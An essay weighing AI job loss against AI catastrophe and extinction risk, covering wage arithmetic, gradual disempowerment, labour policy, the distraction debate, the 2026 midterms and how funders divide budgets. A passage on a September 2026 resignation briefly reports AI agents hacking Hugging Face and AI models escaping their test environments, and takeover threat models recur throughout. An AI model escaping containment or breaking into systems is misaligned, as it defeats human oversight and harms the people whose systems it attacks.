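Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, argues more broadly that if people build AI agents that are better than humans at everything and have different goals, humans will lose out in investment, politics and persuasion as well as in the job market. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying. She concedes that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. However, she argues that people who were no longer employable would hardly still be winning at politics.

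In the online discussion of *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, one reader objected that humanity would survive even if one person owned the AI that did all the work, because that person's family would still have food. Others thought the danger is rule by a few developers if AI does what its developers want, and extinction if it doesn't. These objections show that total unemployment need not end humanity, which Grace had already accepted, but few people would find it reassuring if only one family survived.

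Where to put effort depends partly on whether job loss and catastrophe share a cause or one leads to the other. Grace mostly describes a shared cause, AI with the wrong goals. In that case, alignment research could reduce both harms, while income support would help the unemployed but leave the AI's goals unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues describe how job loss could lead to catastrophe by weakening people's hold on power, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Alignment research alone would not prevent that, but some labour policies might help.

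Whittlestone also describes how job losses could lead to catastrophe. At a 2023 Senate hearing, she recalls, Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. People mocked the remark, but Whittlestone now thinks the two threats may be more closely connected than they sound. If AI did almost all the work, humans might have too little power to control the resources they need to survive.

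She admits that this depends on debatable assumptions, including that AI will do most cognitive work better than people, that firms will automate most valuable work, and that humans will fail to keep high-level control of the economy. Someone who gave these three assumptions probabilities of 60%, 50% and 20%, each conditional on the earlier ones, would put the chance of all three at 6%. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can doubt each step and still arrive at a risk comparable to common estimates for AI takeover.

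### Keeping a job when AI is better at everything

Economists can dispute the first link in the chain with the principle of comparative advantage. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* explains the principle by considering what else computing power could be used for. In an invented example, an hour of computing can either design products worth $1,000 or run a robot that cooks ten meals. A person can cook two meals an hour but is very bad at design. The robot would need a fifth of an hour of computing to cook two meals, and that computing could instead produce $200 worth of designs, so it makes sense to pay a person up to $200 an hour to cook.

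Employing a person also has costs that AI avoids, such as training and correcting mistakes. The most an employer would pay is:

highest wage = (human output ÷ AI output) × value of an hour of computing − extra cost of employing a person

Suppose the extra cost is $3 an hour and the worker needs $8 an hour to live:

| Value of an hour of computing in its best remaining use | Highest hourly wage | Result |
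|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $197 | Very well paid |
| $100 | $17 | Enough to live on |
| $50 | $7 | A job, but not enough to live on |
| $20 | $1 | A job, but almost no pay |
| $10 | Below zero | No job |

The value of computing falls as companies build more of it, because they put it to its most valuable uses first. In this example, the wage stops covering the worker's living costs when an hour of computing is worth less than $55, and the job disappears below $15. Better robots also lower the wage. If the robot could cook 100 meals an hour, the highest wage in the first row would be $17 instead of $197. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* compares the worker in the last row to chimpanzees, which nobody employs because training them costs more than their work is worth.

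It still expects low wages to be a bigger problem than permanent unemployment. Even if AI could do 99% of tasks, the remaining 1% might employ everyone, provided demand for those tasks grew enough. Prices could also fall along with wages, so that $7 bought what $8 used to. But land and energy are limited, and AI companies would also bid for them. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* rightly observes that comparative advantage does not predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will own the gains.

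Full employment doesn't guarantee political influence either. If a million cooks strike for one eight-hour workday, replacing them with AI costs $1.6 billion when the computing needed to do an hour of their work costs $200, but only $32 million when it costs $4. A country could have full employment and still have workers whose strikes would cost little. Wages and labour's share of national income are therefore better warnings of disempowerment than the unemployment rate.

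A different objection is that conflict, not unemployment, would kill people. Retired people live without jobs, and a family with a farm could feed itself even if nobody would pay for its labour. The family would be in danger only if someone took the farm. On this view, catastrophe happens when AI systems or the people who control them want land and energy that belong to others and are strong enough to seize them.

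This seems right about the immediate danger, and it is a reason to put alignment ahead of employment policy. But many people have neither a farm nor savings. Those who do own something rely on courts and police to protect it. These institutions serve ordinary people partly because they depend on them for taxes and staff, so people who lose their economic value could become easier to rob.

### Policies that protect power as well as income

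A basic income gives people money to live on, but Whittlestone points out that this is very different from giving them power in a society where they have no jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could also give the state economic leverage over citizens who depend on it. A useful test for any labour policy is whether the people who benefit from it could prevent the people who pay for it from stopping if they wanted to twenty years from now.

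*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people could lose their influence while staying numerous and prosperous, but that the loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. Policies that keep recovery possible, such as ensuring fair elections and an army that would obey the results, may therefore matter more than the size of any payment.

| Policy | Effect on income | Effect on human power |
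|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance and retraining | Reduces temporary losses | Small, and only while human work is still valuable |
| Basic income from the yearly budget | Replaces lost wages | Small, because a later government can cut it |
| Tax on AI use | Pays for other support | Mixed, because the state comes to rely on AI for revenue |
| Shares in AI companies for every citizen | Pays dividends | Moderate, if the shares carry votes and nobody can confiscate them |
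| Laws that keep judges, police and soldiers human | Protects a few jobs | Potentially large, because these people can refuse orders |
| Public statistics on AI's share of GDP | None | Indirect, through early warning |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgements. Shares, for example, may protect people less than they seem to. Kulveit and colleagues note that the English landed aristocracy held a strong position when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

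Whittlestone suggests keeping certain jobs human, and which jobs matter most depends on what the policy is meant to protect. To protect incomes, it would start with occupations that employ many people, such as call-centre work, whereas to protect people's power it would start with politics, infrastructure and the security forces, even if few people work there. Such rules give up some of the benefits of AI, so companies and governments will be tempted to get around them, and countries without them may gain an advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

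However, income support is also relevant to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford what they need to survive. A reliable income would prevent this. People with some money are also freer to campaign and strike than people who are struggling to eat.

A policy that protects both income and power should get credit for both. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, the safety grant was worth $3.4 billion and the labour grant $2.25 billion. They would be worth the same if the labour grant also lowered the risk of extinction by about one in three million. Research on job placement probably wouldn't do that, but research on who should control automated police forces might.

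### Using anger over job loss to stop AI

Anger over job loss might lead people to demand an end to the research that also threatens their lives. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, proposes using unrest over automation to win an international ban on frontier AI research. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents for this purpose. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a serious accident may not happen in time, and that companies could dismiss a small one as a glitch. Mass layoffs are harder to explain away, and unions have members in many countries and know how to organise them.

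The plan works only if the layoffs are fast. When jobs disappear slowly, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people worried about extinction might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income.

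They admit that this is ethically dubious. They defend it by saying that most people already allow firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. But a ban on frontier AI would give up many of those benefits, so the plan would harm workers as automation usually does, without much of the usual justification. Opposing a basic income so that unemployed people stay angry also uses their suffering as a tool, which is worse than failing to prevent it.

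The plan could also increase the danger. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Unions would also be unlikely to trust allies who had done nothing to prevent the layoffs. They consider having some people speed up automation while others organise the workers who lose their jobs, but this might fail as soon as the public found out. Angry workers might also demand a ban on alignment research.

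If Karnofsky is right about the order of events, the unrest may also come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for more powerful AI only if earlier versions make money, so widespread automation should come before AI that threatens humanity. So far investors have kept paying without seeing mass layoffs. Spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times, while unemployment stayed near 4%. Firms have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer young people. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this slow kind of job loss to produce the least resistance.

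Campaigners could keep the alliance with unions and drop the rest of the plan. They could support wage insurance and a basic income now, and in return ask unions to back limits on frontier research. That would probably produce less anger, but nobody would have to make workers' lives worse or hide what they were doing.

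## Testing whether attention to one harm crowds out the other

Unions and people who fear extinction can work together only if concern about both problems can grow at the same time. Many critics of the AI safety movement think the two concerns compete. Their argument, usually called the distraction objection, has three steps:

1. Talk of human extinction draws the attention of voters, journalists and politicians.
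2. Attention is limited, so present harms such as job loss get less of it.
3. Governments and funders therefore do less about those harms.

The second step can fail if total attention to AI grows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislature holds 20 hearings a year on AI, half of them about jobs, and an extinction scare then cuts jobs' share to 30%. If there are still 20 hearings, the number about jobs falls from 10 to 6. But if the scare doubles the total to 40, the number about jobs rises to 12 despite the smaller share. The number about jobs falls only if the total stays below about 33.

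### Where the objection comes from

The objection spread in May 2023, after AI executives and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Undark's *AI Creators Want Us to Believe AI Is an Existential Threat. Why?* (2023), a law professor argued that warning about a hypothetical threat costs companies much less than dealing with the job displacement and inequality they already cause. The professor expected action on extinction risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. In VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru compared the constant talk of extinction to a cyberattack that floods a website with traffic until nobody else can reach it.

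Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, blame the crowding out on how longtermists rank problems. They accept that work on present and distant harms could in theory help each other. But once longtermists count future generations, they argue, no present harm can compete with extinction, and human rights don't enter the calculation. This is a fair criticism of arguments that rest on 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, but not of every expected-value calculation. A comparison that counts only people now alive can put lasting mass unemployment ahead of a small risk of extinction.

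Müller and Spielkamp also point out that the funder now called Coefficient Giving had put $336 million into AI safety, and that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence that people worried about extinction have influence. It would support the objection only if Heinrich did less about jobs as a result, or if the donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms, and Müller and Spielkamp give no evidence of either. They would rather attention went to assessing AI's effects on human rights, election misinformation, the spread of data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI.

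### The case for making work a safety issue

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, address AI researchers directly. They argue that the greatest immediate risk may be that workers lose their agency and economic dignity, and that safety research has given this relatively little attention. They describe six ways in which AI could harm people's working lives:

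- Companies compete to release poorly tested systems, and society pays for the consequences later. Workers who can no longer predict their income find it harder to plan, save and borrow.
- Automation moves faster than people can retrain, and favours those who are already highly skilled.
- Most of the gains go to people who own companies, while workers lose bargaining power.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI that richer countries build and regulate.
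- Students learn less. In one experiment, students who used GPT-4 as a crutch for practice maths problems did worse when they had to work alone.
- Companies train AI on the work of writers and artists, often without paying them, and the AI then competes with them.

One study cited as evidence of displacement found that online freelance job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out, and posts for making images fell by 17% after image generators came out.

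Some of their proposals are ordinary labour policy, such as better unemployment insurance, wider safety nets and retraining. Others would change how companies build AI, by having developers disclose their training data and label AI-generated content with hidden watermarks. A law would have to require the watermarks, because a company that added them on its own might lose customers to rivals that didn't. The proposals would also have unions and independent researchers help write AI policy, so that large companies don't control the rules.

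For creative workers, they favour royalties based on what each person's work contributes. In a made-up example, a system earns $100 if it is trained on two writers' books, $60 with only the first writer's, $20 with only the second's and nothing with neither. The first writer's books add $60 if they are added to the training data first and $80 if they are added second, so that writer gets the average, $70. The second writer gets $30 by the same method. Such royalties might help a novelist, but probably not an accountant, whose work is much harder to trace in the training data.

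Hazra and colleagues also argue against the view that AI safety should cover only catastrophes. They say that economic decline could add to accumulative risk, and that people are too bad at judging distant catastrophes for the field to focus only on those. They want safety researchers to work on both jobs and catastrophe. Their paper gives reasons to think the field has neglected jobs, but it doesn't show that interest in extinction caused the neglect. Safety researchers may have left the subject to labour economists.

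The two agendas can still conflict over particular laws. Hazra and colleagues want developers to publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that a few companies can't dominate the industry. Someone who fears engineered pandemics may want the weights kept private, because a terrorist could remove the safeguards from a published model and nobody could withdraw it. Hazra and colleagues also doubt that slowing AI down would work, since development might move to other countries. More attention to both problems would not settle either dispute.

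### Whether talk of extinction causes the neglect

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the objection as a formal argument. Its first premise lists four effects of talking about extinction, and they dispute each one:

| Supposed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. |
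| Technology executives dominate the debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives already had power. In the tobacco and energy industries, they usually played risks down. |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did when it took Gemini's image generator offline. |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

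The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention isn't always fixed, and that extra investment could pay for work on present harms too. They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, but admit that some distraction is possible. A company could talk about abstract future systems while playing down the damage its products do now, or a legislature could wait to regulate companies until AI reaches some future level of ability. Researchers also face trade-offs, because removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

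Most of their examples concern deepfakes and bias rather than work. The main exception is President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered job displacement among other harms. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so sceptical readers may want evidence from elsewhere.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports that she and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from before November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical ways of reducing risks. In academic research, then, concern about extinction had not crowded out work on more immediate technical problems. But most of the papers concerned engineering and cybersecurity, so the review provides little evidence on whether jobs got enough attention.

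The objection is more plausible for philanthropy, where about seven times as much money is aimed directly at catastrophe as at AI and jobs. But this gap doesn't prove that one cause took money from the other. A donor who gives to AI safety because they fear extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention or kept the money. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest known funder of work on AI and jobs, also pays for work on catastrophic risks.

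### The Zurich experiments

The best direct test of the objection is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

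Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who read about existential risks and people who read nothing:

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* (study 1) | +0.25* |
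| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* (study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (study 2) | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that is still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is no consistent sign that they made people care less about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

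The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, where the usual limit is 0.05). The fall was probably chance, though it could be a real sign of distraction. It did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them about every kind of outcome, whereas the second asked each about only one.

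Hoes and Gilardi tested whether people who read about extinction become less worried about other harms. The distraction objection is mostly about people who have to choose between harms. A senator can stay just as worried about layoffs and still use the year's only AI hearing to ask about extinction. A foundation has to divide a limited budget, and an editor has to decide what goes on the front page. The experiments didn't force choices like these, because participants could give every harm a high rating. In addition, the control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops its story about extinction may run one about layoffs instead. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also have much less effect than months of news coverage.

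Hoes concludes in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments are good evidence about what the public worries about, but not about how legislators, funders or newsrooms divide their time and money.

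### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A resignation in September 2026 provided a test outside the laboratory. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

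Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and the independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The resignation also prompted Amodei and the heads of other AI companies to call for a slowdown, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The law professor's prediction of white papers and workshops no longer matches the response well. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that such warnings could cost AI companies a lot by delaying data centres and hurting their plans to sell shares.

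The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the media paid attention to the wrong danger. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare the responses to Coxon and to a series of hacks that summer, in which swarms of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The hacks were real evidence of a serious risk but got orders of magnitude less news coverage. They suggest this is because people hear about hacks every day and these did no known harm to the public, whereas the thought of extinction is frightening. They believe people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings make AI less safe.

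This is strong evidence for the first step of the distraction objection, since a warning about extinction drew far more attention than a well-documented incident. It's weaker evidence for the second. The hacks had received little coverage before Coxon posted, so his posts can't have taken coverage away from them and may even have brought them some. Huamani, reporting on the resignation for the Associated Press, also wrote that AI models had escaped from their test environments. Two days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic announced that it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* says this news added to Democrats' demands for regulation.

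The risks that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to take more seriously include cyberattacks and pandemics, which are also catastrophic. Their complaint is therefore mainly that one catastrophic risk overshadows others, which is little evidence about whether jobs are overshadowed too. Big Technology gives some reason to think they were, because it describes a public debate in which only two opinions were being heard, that AI may well kill everyone and that such warnings are marketing. Nobody seems to have checked whether newspapers ran fewer stories about layoffs that month.

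Economic complaints may even have helped Coxon's warning to spread. Lichtenberg notes that public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about electricity prices. Many people were therefore already angry at AI companies when Coxon posted. Lichtenberg also mentions "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. These can start almost by accident and spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

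The Zurich experiments can't settle the matter because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while causes compete mostly for salience. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish concern, which people express when asked about a subject, from salience, which is how the subject ranks against everything else. Polls from this period show a wide gap between the two. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a survey in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. Yet according to Narayanan and Kapoor, only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI or other advancing technology as the country's most important issue.

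### Jobs and safety in the 2026 midterms

Several candidates in the American elections of November 2026 combined economic and existential fears about AI. The Democratic senator Mark Warner had already done so by June. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, quote him describing the perfect bogeyman as a fear that robots will take over and that nobody will have a job. In his victory speech, Georgia's Jon Ossoff attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. The congressman Greg Casar promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

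Campaign groups combined the issues too. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. One of its affiliates, Jobs and Democracy PAC, backed Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Bores lost his primary, but the affiliate's name suggests that the group saw jobs as a way to win support for safety laws.

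The midterm results are harder to interpret. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, a rival group that wants light regulation, had 41 winners out of 48, with two races still undecided, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. In the CBS News (2026) exit poll, voters most often chose the economy as their top issue, followed by the state of democracy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives AI more weight, ranking it perhaps fourth or fifth among the reasons for the backlash.

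So concerns about jobs and safety mostly combined during the campaign, although neither seems to have decided the result. Combining them was easy because a candidate can blame the same companies for both and doesn't have to choose between them in a speech. Congress can't avoid that choice as easily, because its time is limited and many bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Early plans for the new Congress focus more on safety than on jobs. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts hearings on safety incidents, proposals for independent audits of AI models before release, and a dispute over whether developers should be liable for harm. Wiblin's suggestions include protecting AI models from theft, limiting chip exports to China and protecting whistleblowers. Neither list includes wage insurance or income support. The closest proposal, in the National Law Review list, is a tax on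 AI and data centres, which could help displaced workers if Congress chose to spend the money on them.

This is some evidence for the distraction objection, but the lists are about AI regulation, and Congress may deal with unemployment through its ordinary work on taxes and benefits. A fairer test would compare the time its labour committees spend on AI in 2026 and 2027. If that time grows along with hearings on safety, the objection will look weak, at least for Congress.

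### Whether job loss crowds out catastrophe

Attention to job loss can also crowd out concern about catastrophic risk. Somebody who hears about AI mainly as a threat to jobs may assume that retraining and benefits are enough, and ignore the danger of losing control of AI. If attention is limited, job loss has some advantages in attracting it. The Americans in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones even after reading about extinction, and displaced workers can already campaign and vote.

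The safety movement may have made this worse by avoiding publicity, which leaves most of the public debate to other concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long hoped a small group of very clever people could quietly save the world, partly for fear that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the arguments about extinction, but they agree with the safety movement that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters, and they provide some of the best evidence for this. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic,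 but governments never carried out most of them. Even after Covid-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main cause is that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

Their explanation suggests that if layoffs and the risk of a pandemic both grow, layoffs will probably get money first. But it does not prove that spending on one harm reduces spending on the other. Governments neglected pandemics for years before anyone worried about AI and jobs, and American unemployment insurance was inadequate long before most politicians had heard of superintelligence. So the neglect of either harm does not show that attention to the other caused it.

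Data centres could compete for attention more strongly than either harm. Forty-three cities voted in November to restrict them, and local complaints about electricity bills are easier for a politician to act on than mass unemployment or an AI takeover. A legislator who has voted for a moratorium might feel that they have dealt with AI. A moratorium would do little for people who have already lost their jobs, but it could affect catastrophic risk. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. That might slow development of the most advanced AI and give safety researchers more time, or it might move construction to countries with weaker rules.

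## Dividing the effort and knowing when to revise

Concern about one harm may not reduce concern about the other, but each dollar or working day can be spent on only one of them. The right way to divide money and time depends on who is deciding as well as on which problem ranks higher.

### How much the decider can spend

A small donor can usually ignore diminishing returns. Someone who gives $1,000 to AI safety adds less than a millionth to the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026, so their last dollar does practically as much good as their first. The whole $1,000 should therefore go to whichever looks better, AI safety or labour policy, even if the difference is slight. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky argues that large funders should support several causes, but he doesn't think this argument applies to an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000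 a year.

A funder with $1 billion is in a different position, because it would provide more than half of the safety field's money. It may run out of excellent safety projects while excellent labour projects still lack money. Small donors can together have the same effect, since a million people giving $1,000 each also add $1 billion. Each should therefore consider what the others will probably give this year.

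A government can't leave either harm to somebody else, but it still has to decide how much to spend on each. One method is to fund a minimum for each first, such as a working unemployment insurance system and a basic defence against pandemics, and then spend the rest wherever each extra dollar does the most good. Suppose, with invented figures, that the minimum costs $3 billion for workers and $1 billion for catastrophic risk. A government with $10 billion would then have $6 billion left. Even if all of that went to catastrophic risk, workers would still get $3 billion.

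### Which skills a person has

Suppose the average new worker does four times as much good working on catastrophic risk as on job loss. A labour economist who is ten times as productive in labour policy as in technical safety research would still do 2.5 times as much good by staying in labour policy as by switching. A machine-learning researcher with the opposite strengths would do 40 times as much good working on catastrophic risk as on job loss. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree on which problem ranks higher and rightly choose to work on different ones.

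Each problem also needs more than one kind of skill. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, suggests several projects that suit economists, such as a quarterly survey of AI's effect on call-centre workers' pay and hours, or research on how poorer countries could raise taxes if wages shrink. An economist who would rather work with the safety field could apply to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. A machine-learning researcher who cares most about jobs could build the AI simulations of whole economies that Siddarth and Zaremba want to fund. Todd says that work on AI risk needs managers, lawyers and communications staff, among others, and sees a particular shortage of government officials who understand the technology.

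A person's impact also depends on who would do the job otherwise. If the runner-up for a safety research post would do it 90% as well, the person who takes it adds only a tenth of what the post achieves, plus whatever the runner-up does instead. An economist who starts a useful project that nobody else would have started adds everything the project achieves.

People can also use fit as an excuse to stay where they are, because most would like to hear that their current job is the most important one. A quick way to test fit is to do a short project in each field, or apply for jobs in both, before deciding.

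### Acting on more than one moral view

Many people are unsure which moral view is right, and the views can recommend opposite choices. The foundation can either make a safety grant that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million or pay $50,000 each to 2,000 displaced workers. If it adds up benefits to people alive today, the safety grant is 34 times as good. If it compares the benefit to each person, as contractualists do, it weighs about $10 per American against $50,000 per worker, and the payments look 5,000 times as good. Suppose the foundation is 60% confident in adding up benefits and 40% confident in contractualism.

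It could choose the option with the higher expected value, weighting each option's value on each view by its confidence in that view. But this requires a common scale, and the two views don't share one. If the better option on each view is set to 1, safety scores 0.60 and the payments score 0.42. If the worse option on each view is set to 1, safety scores 20.8 (0.6 × 34 + 0.4 × 1) and the payments score about 2,001 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5,000).

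It could also split the budget in proportion to its confidence in each view. This is a simple form of worldview diversification, which Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defines as dividing resources across several sets of assumptions about what matters and how change happens.

| Method, for an illustrative $100 million | Safety | Displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value, better option on each view = 1 | $100 million | $0 |
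| Maximise expected value, worse option on each view = 1 | $0 | $100 million |
| Split by confidence | $60 million | $40 million |

The methods also respond differently to unlikely views with enormous stakes. Suppose the foundation becomes 1% confident that it should count Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in full. On that view, the safety grant is about a billion times as good as the payments. On the second scale, this 1% adds ten million points to safety and outweighs everything else. Under a split by confidence, the same 1% directs only $1 million to safety.

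Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one overall, because it doubts that any neutral standard exists for comparing them. It takes seriously the best argument against splitting, which is that with perfect information one worldview would probably turn out far better than the rest, and that a philanthropist, unlike an investor, doesn't go bankrupt by betting everything on a wrong guess. It accepts that splitting won't produce the best possible result by any single standard.

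Diminishing returns are a second reason to split the budget, even if a common scale exists. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others, and guesses that ten times the money in one area achieves only about twice as much. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best area and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Spreading the money evenly then achieves 14 units, while putting it all into the best area achieves about 10 (5 × 2).

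The best division may still be unequal. If returns follow a smooth curve with the same property, the best division gives about 53% to the best worldview and achieves nearly 16 units. If the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, giving it everything would beat an equal split.

Karnofsky also argues from fairness. Before knowing who will be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will share it among everyone's causes. If ten people made this agreement, the rich one would give up nine tenths of the budget but, at the same rate of return, lose only half of the good it could do for their own cause.

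A small donor can't use diminishing returns to justify splitting a donation, but can still be torn between values that have no common scale. In that case, splitting $1,000 is reasonable but not required.

Sometimes the foundation can do better than any split by funding one project that both views rate highly. If a project were 70% as good as the best option on each view, spending the whole $100 million on it would do as much good, on each view, as spending $70 million on that view's favourite. The split would give the two favourites only $60 million and $40 million. Todd looks for work that helps, or is at least roughly neutral, from many perspectives. Few projects are likely to do so well on both views.

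### What funders, companies and governments do

Coefficient Giving is putting far more money into catastrophic risk from AI than into AI and jobs. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding this work mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before a possible wave of new donations. It expects to spend $10 million to $30 million through its call for proposals on AI's effects on health and prosperity, which is 1% to 3% of the 2026 safety figure.

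Global health is the other main beneficiary of Coefficient Giving's diversification. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* notes that Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. A funder can therefore diversify across moral views without dividing its money between catastrophe and job loss. If it wants to help people alive today, it will usually start with the poorest, and preventing malaria helps them much more cheaply than wage insurance helps Americans. Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula for balancing its worldviews.

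The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may favour economic work over AI resilience. It planned to invest at least $1 billion over a year in curing diseases, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Its initial commitment to economic work is nearly twice the resilience grants it had mentioned by November. Siddarth and Zaremba want governments to have tested options ready before they urgently need them, which explains why the foundation should start now but not why jobs should get that share.

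In his June essay, Amodei gives separate reasons for acting on each harm. He used to support only transparency rules for AI models, because laws written too early might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify mandatory testing, as with aircraft. On jobs, he wants policy to slow the losses and support people financially while society works out how they can find purpose with less work. Amodei's company calls these two sides of the same challenge, and has committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

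He doesn't explain how to divide a fixed budget because he doesn't propose one. Testing AI models costs a government little compared with income support for millions of people, so the two plans compete mainly for Congress's time.

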